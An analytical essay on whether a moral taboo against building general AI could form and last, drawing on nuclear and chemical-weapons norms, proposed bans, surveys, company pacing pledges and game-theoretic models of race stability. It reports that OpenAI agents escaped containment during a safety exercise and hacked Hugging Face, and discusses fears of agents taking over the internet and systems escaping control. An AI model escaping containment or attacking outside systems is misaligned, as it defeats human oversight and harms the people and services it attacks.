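Opponents of general AI mostly have to describe a disaster that has not happened, whereas opponents of nuclear weapons and land mines could show photographs of the victims. Korzekwa found that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He could not tell whether these events changed people's minds or simply gave them a memorable example, but such examples help campaigners either way.

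Supporters of a ban answer that waiting for a disaster would be reckless. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asks governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can act before there are victims. Hiroshima's role in creating the nuclear taboo is also easy to exaggerate, since the taboo took shape only years later.

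A limited AI disaster might not produce a taboo either. Korzekwa thinks Chernobyl made a good case for safer reactors, but much of the public concluded that nuclear power should be abolished, and nobody had planned either reaction. After an AI accident, the public could just as easily conclude that AI needs better safeguards. Companies would prefer that conclusion, and it is the one they have offered so far. A disaster large enough to be certain to turn the public against general AI might leave nobody able to ban it.

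### A ban defined by the disaster

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a company could move from a very capable system to a general one without its own engineers knowing exactly when. People already disagree about whether the systems of 2026 count as general AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, declared that "superintelligence is arriving". He was reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic who believed he had used the company's AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had yet verified the proof. If enough people come to believe that general AI already exists and that life continues as normal, a taboo on building it will be hard to start.

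Campaigners often define the AI they want to ban as any that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* that such a rule cannot take effect until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. This objection is slightly too strong, because a court could forbid a system in advance if experts thought it dangerous. But experts disagree about which systems are dangerous, so the definition would leave the court to settle that dispute.

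tsvibt asks whether vague definitions matter so much, given that the law already handles difficult ones, such as the mental states that distinguish murder from manslaughter. Hernandez replies that society survives a mistaken verdict in a murder trial, and that the threat of prison discourages people from testing the boundary. She expects a ban on general AI to resemble the European Union's AI Act, which forbids companies to sell or use certain systems but not to build them, and which relies mainly on fines. A company could then treat the fine as a cost of doing business, as the parents at the day-care centres seem to have done.

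A reader working in Tokyo offered a counterexample in a reply to Hernandez's article. Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some of its rules vague and punishes companies that follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, which discourages them from getting close to the limits of what is allowed. This may work for a trusted authority within one country, but no such authority has power over both the United States and China, and each would suspect the other of reading a vague rule in its own favour.

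### A ban on large training runs

Computing power is much easier to measure. Developers train a model by running arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and more operations generally produce a more capable model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. If each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly two years to reach the upper limit, which would give inspectors time to notice.

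A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate, with a companion in the House, would pause training above 10^25 operations until a federal review system exists, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The draft treaty would forbid training it again, but the bill would allow it. Neither threshold is a focal point in Schelling's sense, because 10^24 stands out no more than 10^25.

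A fixed limit on computing operations also permits more capable systems each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a system that needs 10^25 operations today would need 10^24 in about two years and 10^22 in a little over six, when the treaty would no longer require anyone to report it. Sudden advances can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

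For this reason the treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but think it necessary here, because a limit on chips alone would eventually require monitoring home computers. They concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence, a worse concentration of power. That argument assumes someone could control it, which they elsewhere think unlikely. If nobody could, the case for the treaty would be stronger.

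Although the treaty's title mentions only superintelligence, it aims to stop progress before anyone builds a general AI able to automate AI research, so it would forbid at least some general AI. But it would not make building general AI taboo in the sense used here. Scher and colleagues call superintelligence premature, argue that even a 10 percent risk of extinction should be unacceptable, and list conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of success in making AI systems do what people intend. A government persuaded by this reasoning has a strong reason to wait, and a reason to start again once the conditions are met. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

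### Lines drawn by test scores and by features

Some proposals would restrict systems based on what they can do, regardless of what it took to build them. One campaigner who answered Hernandez would combine limits on size and computing power with a ban on any model expected to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Leading models passed that score years ago, so the ban would forbid rebuilding systems that millions of people use.

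OpenAI's leaders proposed industry limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They suggested measuring this with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and with other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published. The company wants the limits to rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, which may be sensible regulation but makes them a poor basis for a taboo.

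Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence comes closest to what people fear, a system that could replace them. But each is a matter of degree, and a company could lower one for an inspection. Hernandez suggests naming more specific things a system could do, such as copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people. She offers these as illustrations, and nobody has yet turned them into tests that rival governments would accept.

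Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium, the amounts inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. People feel horror at the bomb rather than at those amounts, but physics connects the two. Computing power is also easy to inspect and arouses no feelings, but it has no such clear connection to extinction and replacement, which people feel strongly about and inspectors can't easily check for. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run would be dangerous. Until scientists reach some agreement on that, a company that exceeds the limit can argue that it broke a technical rule but did nothing wrong.

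### The four pathways applied to AI

Tannenwald traced the nuclear taboo to leaders' conscience, the use of stigma against rivals, public pressure and repeated non-use. Some of these could help create a taboo on building general AI much more easily than others.

Some company leaders have begun to speak as if conscience might stop them. Wang urged his industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. But in the same statement they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Truman could halt the atomic bombing by his own order, and no other country had the bomb. But an AI executive who stops leaves the work to competitors, and Scher and colleagues report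 that Elon Musk has given this as his reason for taking part. Conscience could do more if it moved the American and Chinese leaders to act together.

China has less reason to stigmatise general AI than the Soviet Union had to stigmatise the bomb, because China is close enough to hope to build it first. The many states without leading AI companies have more to gain from a stigma. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their interest in pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. The land mine ban spread without American support, so states without leading AI companies could start a norm against general AI. But that norm would not prevent general AI if the United States and China ignored it.

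Public pressure is the least settled of the four. Maas judged in 2022 that public aversion, which had helped earlier restraint, was absent or weak for AI, but there are now organised campaigns and bills in Congress. Campaigners against general AI still have no equivalent of strontium-90 in milk, which reached every household and clearly came from the nuclear tests that protesters wanted to stop. Job losses might play that role if people blamed them on the effort to build general AI and not on the employers who dismissed workers.

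A taboo on building general AI cannot yet grow through repeated restraint. People could count the years since Nagasaki in which no one used a nuclear weapon, but general AI has no such starting date, and each new model that companies release without disaster makes building the next one seem more normal. A lasting halt would provide a starting date, but a year without general AI would strengthen the norm only if people believed that someone could have built it and had chosen not to.

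## What opinion and conduct show about such a taboo so far

It is too early to judge a taboo on building general AI by years of restraint, but a young taboo should show in other ways. Tannenwald looked for evidence of the nuclear taboo in discourse, institutions and behaviour. Since late 2025, people have said, drafted and done a good deal about AI that fits these three categories. Whether any of it points to a taboo depends on the reasons they gave.

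Someone who opposes building general AI only because it is dangerous would have no objection left if engineers showed that it was safe, while someone who thinks building it is wrong in itself would still object. Other people complain that a few companies are imposing a danger on everyone without asking. That is a moral complaint, but it would no longer apply if the public agreed to the risk.

### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence

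The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that could end once there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. These conditions address worries about risk and consent. They would not make sense to someone who thought building superintelligence was wrong in itself, just as abolitionists did not offer to accept slavery again if most people came to favour it.

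The introduction to the Statement mentions wider concerns, including the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes the signatories to mean that an action likely to bring about superintelligence is "not okay", at least "not under anything like present conditions". The first phrase is how people talk about a norm, but the second leaves room for building superintelligence later.

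The range of signatories is more impressive than the statement's wording. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they include five Nobel laureates and are the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Support from both parties matters because a norm backed by only one would be in danger whenever that party lost an election.

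The institute wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, an aim that fits Morrow's theory of shared expectations. The number of signatures stood at 32,214 when thezvi wrote, passed 50,000 in the autumn of 2025, and had reached 71,390 by late July 2026, including 5,000 from another group's petition. But most people who signed did so in the first weeks, and the number has grown slowly since. Finnemore and Sikkink describe cascades that speed up, although they counted states, and signing a web page commits nobody to anything.

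Campaigners' best-known figure comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published around the same time. In it, 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The figure combines people who would wait with people who would never build it, and only the second group could be expressing a taboo. Fear alone could explain much of the 64 percent. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

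A single survey answer also can't show how opinion would change if the gains from general AI grew. A study like the one Press, Sagan and Valentino ran on nuclear strikes would give participants a reason to build it, such as a cure for a common cancer or the prospect of a Chinese lead, and vary the size of that cure or lead.

### Opponents who say benefits would not move them

The best evidence of moral refusal comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper in psychology by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. In two studies, they asked representative samples of Americans about four applications of AI. Between 6 and 44 percent of participants objected, depending on the application, and most of the objectors said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial.

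People with a protected value answer this way. If "most" held for each use separately, more than a fifth of Americans would not change their minds about the most disputed use, and only a few percent would not about the least disputed. But Baron and Leshner found that people often back down from such answers, and the AI studies recorded only people's predictions about themselves.

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single underlying attitude, which they call AI moralization, best explained people's answers. They infer that people react morally first and find arguments afterwards. This gives some support to Miller's claim that disgust at one AI product spreads to others, because people who judged each application on its merits would have less reason to reject several at once.

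The questions were about using AI, however, and a taboo on general AI would be about building it. Someone who finds it offensive to let a machine write a eulogy may have no opinion on training runs, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may be terrified of superintelligence. Researchers would need to ask the same people about both to find out whether the two attitudes go together.

Moral conviction can also lead people to withdraw from the argument, which is a problem for a movement that needs to persuade others. *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) makes this complaint in its title. Michael Inzlicht, who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, writes in his introduction to the essay that conversations about AI have become "fever-pitched". He considers AI a normal technology, so he is not a neutral observer of its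 critics.

### Killing by machine

One use of AI does arouse the same unease in many countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, the AI system either advised a person, acted with a person's approval or acted alone.

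Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automatic, and fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country. Some participants held that machines should never make life-and-death decisions, which is a rule about the act itself. But this belief was related mainly to how they rated autonomous killing and did little to predict their view of military AI in general. Their moral objection was largely limited to that one act, so Miller's contagion is evidently not automatic.

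Jungherr and colleagues expected people who thought AI risky to be less willing to see armies use it, but found they were more willing. The researchers suggest that some of these people regard military AI as a strategic necessity because it is dangerous. The finding is only a correlation, so it does not show that warnings make people want the technology. Still, it should worry campaigners who rely on fear, because a public frightened of AI may want its own government to have it first.

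### What a pope, politicians and executives objected to

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) opens with a choice between building "a new Tower of Babel" and building a city where God and humanity live together. Anadolu's *Inside Pope Leo’s AI warning and the Vatican’s challenge to Big Tech* quotes him as writing that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". That statement is unconditional and based on human dignity, so an AI system could not satisfy his objection by passing a safety test.

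Pope Leo does not seem to mean, though, that nobody may build a machine that outperforms people at mental work. Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power* reports that he wrote that AI systems already "often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity" and bring real benefits, but only imitate some functions of the mind. On this view, a machine could be very capable without surpassing humanity. OSV News' *Pope Leo's AI encyclical warns of temptation to build future excluding God* quotes him defending "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI", which concerns how quickly AI is put to use, not whether it is built. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside him at the launch, whereas a pope condemning poison gas would be unlikely to share a platform with a manufacturer of it.

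American politicians who want a ban mostly talk about danger. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. In the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders argues that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide the future of humanity, and Casar complains that advanced AI is less regulated than a food truck.

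Sanders made similar comparisons in a Senate speech in early December, when he called AI a national emergency. Giella reports that he compared it to an unsafe toy and to a restaurant that makes its customers ill, and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Making toys and running restaurants are not generally considered wrong, so these comparisons express a concern about safety without implying that building AI is wrong in itself. His complaint that oligarchs are deciding for everyone is closer to a moral objection, but it concerns who builds the technology and with whose permission.

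Supporters of a ban in Britain appeal openly to national interest. Alex Sobel, the Labour member of parliament who introduced a bill there, argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, holds that no state has an interest in anyone developing what nobody can control, and that this shared interest may be the surest basis for cooperation. If every government accepted these arguments, none would see any gain in winning the race, and restraint would need no taboo. But the arguments would give no reason for restraint to a government that came to think it could control the system.

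People in the industry use moral language too, but not about building AI itself. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants limits on how far AI may exceed people. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he explained that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more". When reports suggested that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought humanity should surrender its free will to AI, he called the claim absurd.

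Price treats a denial as a sign that others hold a norm, and by that standard a norm may be forming against giving up human control. Companies could accept this norm much more easily than a taboo on building general AI, because each can promise to keep control and continue building. In Goddard and Larkin's terms, companies and campaigners would be competing to show which norm applies, and "keep humans in charge" could become established instead of the campaigners' "do not build it".

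### Bills and no law

As of early December 2026, no law or treaty in force forbade building general AI. The closest text was the bill that Sanders introduced in the Senate on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. The bill therefore covers general AI, despite its name. The announcement three weeks earlier had described systems that "surpass" human intelligence, so either the threshold was lowered or the announcement was loosely worded.

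The Sanders bill is closer in form to a taboo than the Statement is. Its ban is permanent and covers development as well as deployment (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A company that broke the ban could face a "corporate death penalty", and a new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors liken the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This comparison may lead Americans to class building general AI with building a nuclear bomb, much as the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" once grouped nuclear weapons with poison gas.

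The bill remains in a congressional committee. Democrats won both chambers in November, but a Republican president can veto what they pass. Bannon and Sanders have allied against data centres, and voters approved 46 of 47 local measures to restrict them by Giella's count, more than the roughly 33 that Landes reported. Those votes were mostly about local costs, so they are poor evidence of support for a ban on general AI.

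The British bill is even less likely to pass. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prevent the development of superintelligence within the United Kingdom. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning that the government does not sponsor it. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

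A draft bill of March 2026 for a moratorium on new data centres quotes the Statement on Superintelligence in its findings as one of the reasons for acting (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), so discourse can feed into proposed laws. But the bill has not passed and does not yet narrow what anyone can defend doing, which makes it better evidence about discourse than about institutions.

Professional codes could matter more than an unpassed bill, since Finnemore and Sikkink attribute much of the internalization of norms to professional training. Computer scientists have no rule against building general AI. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, members should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning, but the code does not list any system they must refuse to build.

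### What the companies gave up

People drew different lessons from the July attack on Hugging Face, splitting in much the same way as they had after Chernobyl. Sanders concluded that Congress should ban superintelligence. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should slow down.

Amodei weighed costs and benefits in public and gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, which engineers call recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He added that pacing does not mean halting, and that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

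Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November. He wrote that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that they could not, "we would stop". This promise is incompatible with a taboo on building general AI, because it makes the decision depend on an estimate of safety. Outsiders also cannot easily hold him to it, because Anthropic makes the estimate.

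Anthropic has accepted some delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future AI, and it has postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and a small first step, and says it could grow.

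Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of models is absurdly small. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop the car. After Amodei's second essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes, for illustration, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point. The waits would then total 84 days, and the company could keep using its older models in the meantime.

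In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". It did so without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same, which is unusual for a firm in a race. This does not mean that anyone there thought the training was wrong. A company can pause for practical reasons, as airlines do when they ground a type of aircraft after a crash until engineers have fixed the fault. OpenAI's leaders also drew a lesson about incentives, that the industry needs shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

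Earlier promises to stop have proved easy to revise. Sanders's office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged to halt or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The cost model describes such a company well, since the company will hold back while it is ahead but not when doing so would let a competitor win.

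Amodei describes one way that companies come to imitate one another's good conduct. Anthropic asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to join. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies become interested in that practice. Miller hoped that talented people would leave AI out of shame, but these recruits move to whichever builder looks most careful. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic spreads good practices only by racing to superintelligence, which leads others to race too. He also suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get the job.

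Tannenwald would look at who has to justify themselves, and AI developers now do so more than they did in 2023. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Three years later he feels he must explain why Anthropic does not stop, and OpenAI proposes that developers should have to demonstrate safeguards before passing each threshold of ability. Such a rule would put part of the burden of proof on developers, but the companies proposed the thresholds themselves and so far also decide whether they have met them.

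### Washington and Beijing

President Trump shows little sign of feeling that burden. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Some officials thought AI might have caused the major outages that disrupted banks and air travel that autumn, but Giella adds that Trump was not worried. Unlike Dulles, who complained about the nuclear taboo in private, Trump dismisses restraint in public and seems to expect approval for it. Public opinion may yet hurt him politically, but two-thirds of Americans already saw at least a moderate risk, and that had not changed his position.

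His government has nevertheless agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI, a step that Amodei welcomed. American officials speak of a dialogue on superintelligence, while Beijing described it in its statement as a dialogue on AI, so the two sides have not even agreed on what they will discuss. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and both went on adding to their arsenals for years. The channel with China likewise lets each government warn the other when an AI system gets out of control, on the assumption that both will keep building such systems.

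## Whether such a taboo would hold as the gains from building grow

Even if most people in most countries believed that decent governments and companies do not build general AI, the advantage of building it would probably grow for as long as people held back. By contrast, the advantage of using a nuclear weapon probably shrank as the nuclear taboo aged, because armies were getting better conventional weapons.

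### A temptation that grows while people wait

A ban on building general AI would leave most of the computer industry running. Engineers would keep improving chips and software for permitted work, and many of those improvements would also make the forbidden project cheaper and faster. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who leads the institute behind the draft treaty on computing limits, described such a treaty as a stopgap that might hold for 10 or 20 years. After that, he said, someone with a few brilliant ideas might build an extremely powerful system on four desktop computers.

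Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on chips that could prove to outsiders how their owners use them, model what a rising prize does to an agreement between two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one breaks it, the race restarts, and the breaker can expect

U × (1 − p) × q,

where U is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing counts as 0. The agreement is stable while this product stays below 1.

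If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and racing carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, a side expects to gain by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning, assuming extinction is avoided, is above 74 percent. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the threshold falls to 56 percent. Fast detection keeps the chance of winning close to 50 percent, because the other side can restart its own work at once. But when winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much, a side expects to gain even at 50 percent, so better inspection could not preserve the agreement unless the race also came to look more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their result is sensitive to the value of winning. They also treat defeat by a rival as being as bad as extinction, which makes the agreement look more stable than it probably would be.

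The gain from building general AI could also jump, for example during a war in which AI mattered. The invasion of Ukraine had a similar effect on the value of land mines, and five of Russia's neighbours left the treaty banning them within four years. Part of the gain would be moral. As permitted AI got better at medicine, advocates of building general AI could point to patients it might save, and Tetlock found that people object less to a forbidden trade when it is presented as the only way to save lives.

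### Crossing the line in small steps

Because general AI has no clear boundary, developers could reach it through a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last. If regulators let developers exceed a computing limit by 60 percent on five occasions, the limit rises about tenfold, although no single decision looks like the end of the ban. This can happen without anyone attacking the norm, because each developer can agree that building general AI is wrong and still say that its next system is not general yet.

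States could also break an agreement gradually. Aarne and Petrie describe conduct ranging from refusing one inspection, through private research into defeating the monitoring, to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. Their model leaves this out because it assumes the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects a breach. They accept that an agreement's real stability may depend on how well states handle the cases in between.

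As one remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest that after a serious incident, governments could forbid all large computations and then add exceptions for kinds of work known to be safe. Developers would have to justify each step in advance, much as the burden of proof in the nuclear case moved to whoever proposed using the bomb. But the list of exceptions could still grow gradually.

An arbitrary limit can gain respect with age, but governments would have to lower a limit on computing every few years as algorithms improved, so it would have little chance to gain that respect.

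### When one violator is enough

The norm against chemical weapons survived attacks by Iraq and Syria because the prohibition was still worth keeping after each one. But a ban meant to prevent people from losing control of AI has to work nearly every time. If every actor able to build general AI has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year, the chance that nobody builds it in 20 years is about 55 percent with three such actors and about 0.2 percent with 30. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes the actors are independent, but it shows why falling costs weaken the taboo in two ways, by tempting those who could already build general AI and by adding to their number.

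Scher and colleagues want every country in their treaty because they estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their plan includes disrupting other countries' projects if necessary.

Bourgon is more optimistic about what a taboo could do. Tens of thousands of people could edit human embryos by themselves, he says, but hardly any do, because colleagues would ostracise them and funders would withdraw. He concludes that a ban on superintelligence could work without watching everyone. The comparison is good evidence that a taboo can reduce the number of attempts, even when attempts are easy, but weaker evidence that the few remaining attempts would be tolerable. He Jiankui's experiment affected a few children, and the condemnation came in time to discourage others, but condemnation would do little against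 an AI system that had already escaped control.

How much a single breach matters also depends on what the ban covers. If one laboratory built a system that merely matched people at most mental work, governments might find it and shut it down before anyone built something more dangerous. A ban on general AI therefore has a margin for error that a ban on superintelligence alone lacks, but it requires people to give up more.

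### When denial reveals nothing

Price reads a government's denial that it used gas as a sign that the norm still has force. Victims, soil samples and shell fragments can disprove such a denial. A government would deny building general AI whether or not it was doing so in secret, and there would be no victims to contradict it, so the denial would not show whether it respected the norm. Other states would also find fewer breaches to condemn, and Price thinks a norm survives breaches only if others respond to them.

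Suspicion alone could then cause much of the damage of a real breach. Soviet scientists, for example, made biological weapons because they believed the Americans were making them too. Aarne and Petrie point out that a government could arrange for some of its chips to "go missing" and plausibly deny having taken them. If inspectors found one secret data centre, nobody would know how many more there were. The offender could try to restore trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while.

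A company that hides a general AI system cannot sell it, but secrecy suits a government that wants a military or intelligence advantage, or a small group with plans of its own. Public disapproval would therefore restrain companies far more than armies.

### Fear, substitutes and habit

An accident could strengthen the taboo by making the loss of control seem worse. This would raise what Roussel and colleagues call C, the cost of losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win. Suppose an accident raises C from 1 to 3, and the value of winning then grows by 20 percent a year while the fear stays the same. After about three and a half years, C would fall below 1.59, the lowest level at which two equal states can sustain a joint pause. For the taboo to hold as the value of winning kept growing, the fear from one accident would have to be very great or turn into something more lasting.

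A real accident may not be necessary. Bourgon recalls that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, depressed President Reagan, and he believes it did much to bring Reagan to the negotiating table with Gorbachev. That is a large claim about one film, but Reagan's reaction illustrates that leaders can fear something that has not happened to them.

Narrow AI, which does particular tasks rather than most mental work, could reduce the temptation to build general AI by supplying much of the benefit legally. The economist Katrin Schmelz makes a similar point about climate policy in Mother Jones (2026), where she says that offering people alternatives helps to enforce green values. Rich armies found poison gas easier to give up because they had other weapons. But narrow AI is no substitute for the dominance over a rival that general AI might bring, and the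 data centres that run it could also train a forbidden system. Aarne and Petrie warn that if an agreement based on inspection collapsed, its members could redirect all the chips in those data centres at once, and the race that followed might be faster than the one they had stopped.

Habit would work more slowly. After ten years without a frontier project, few engineers would have built careers on one, fewer investors would be waiting for one, and universities would have taught a generation of students that reputable researchers do other things. Mother Jones mentions seat-belt laws and smoking restrictions as rules that have become commonplace, which suggests that legal requirements can become customs. But hardly anyone gains much by breaking those rules, so they offer little evidence that a habit would last when breaking it could make someone rich.

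### Moving two states out of a forced race

Roussel and colleagues leave morality out of their game, but it is easy to add. Let m be the moral cost of racing, whether a government feels it or expects others to impose it. Like everything else in the game, m is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. Subtracting m from the payoff for racing lowers both thresholds. For two equal states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, a state pauses

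- if its rival also pauses, when C ≥ 1.59 − 8.15m;
- even if its rival races, when C ≥ 8.86 − 36.5m.

Suppose both governments think that losing control would be exactly as bad as a safe win would be good, so C is 1.

| Moral cost of racing (m) | C needed to pause with a pausing rival | C needed to pause against a racing rival | World when C is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Preemption: both race |
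| 0.05 | 1.18 | 7.04 | Preemption: both race |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 5.21 | Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to |
| 0.25 | any | any | Safe Harmony: both pause |

When C is 1, racing against a pausing rival is better than pausing by only about 0.07. A moral cost worth a tenth of a win is therefore enough to turn the forced race into a game of trust, in which each government prefers to pause if the other does. A modest norm can thus be decisive between governments that are already frightened, but have little effect otherwise.

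Even then, the norm could fail if the value of winning grew. If the value of a safe win rose by 15 percent while the fear and the moral cost stayed the same, an m of 0.1 would no longer be enough and both states would race. With an m of 0.25, a joint pause would remain possible until the value of winning had nearly doubled.

A norm held by only one state would also help little. With C at 1, a government with an m of 0.25 pauses whatever its rival does, but a rival without the norm races and wins 82 percent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then about 12 percent, compared with 15 percent when both race. The state that is behind also needs a stronger norm before it will join a pause. With a capability gap of 0.2, it needs an m of about 0.15, about twice what equal states need.

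The table assumes racing feels just as wrong when the rival is already racing, which is doubtful. Many people would excuse a government that built general AI because its enemy had begun to, just as governments that renounced gas reserved the right to retaliate with it. A norm with that exception lowers only the first threshold, so it can move two states only as far as Trust, where each still needs a reason to believe the other is pausing. A permanent ban would also need a larger m than these figures suggest, because "pausing" in this game still allows a state to win safely later.

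### Fines, inspectors and conscience

Inspection can supply that reason to believe, but adding enforcement to a norm may weaken it. The best-known evidence is a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, which followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. At the six that introduced a fine of 10 shekels, just under three dollars, late pick-ups rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to 16, and to almost 19 after the fine ended. At the four without a fine, they fell from 10 to about 8.

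The popular explanation is that parents stopped feeling guilty once they could pay. Gneezy and Rustichini offer another that doesn't depend on a change in guilt. The contract did not specify what happened to parents who were often late, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Lateness rose over three or four weeks, as it would if parents were testing this.

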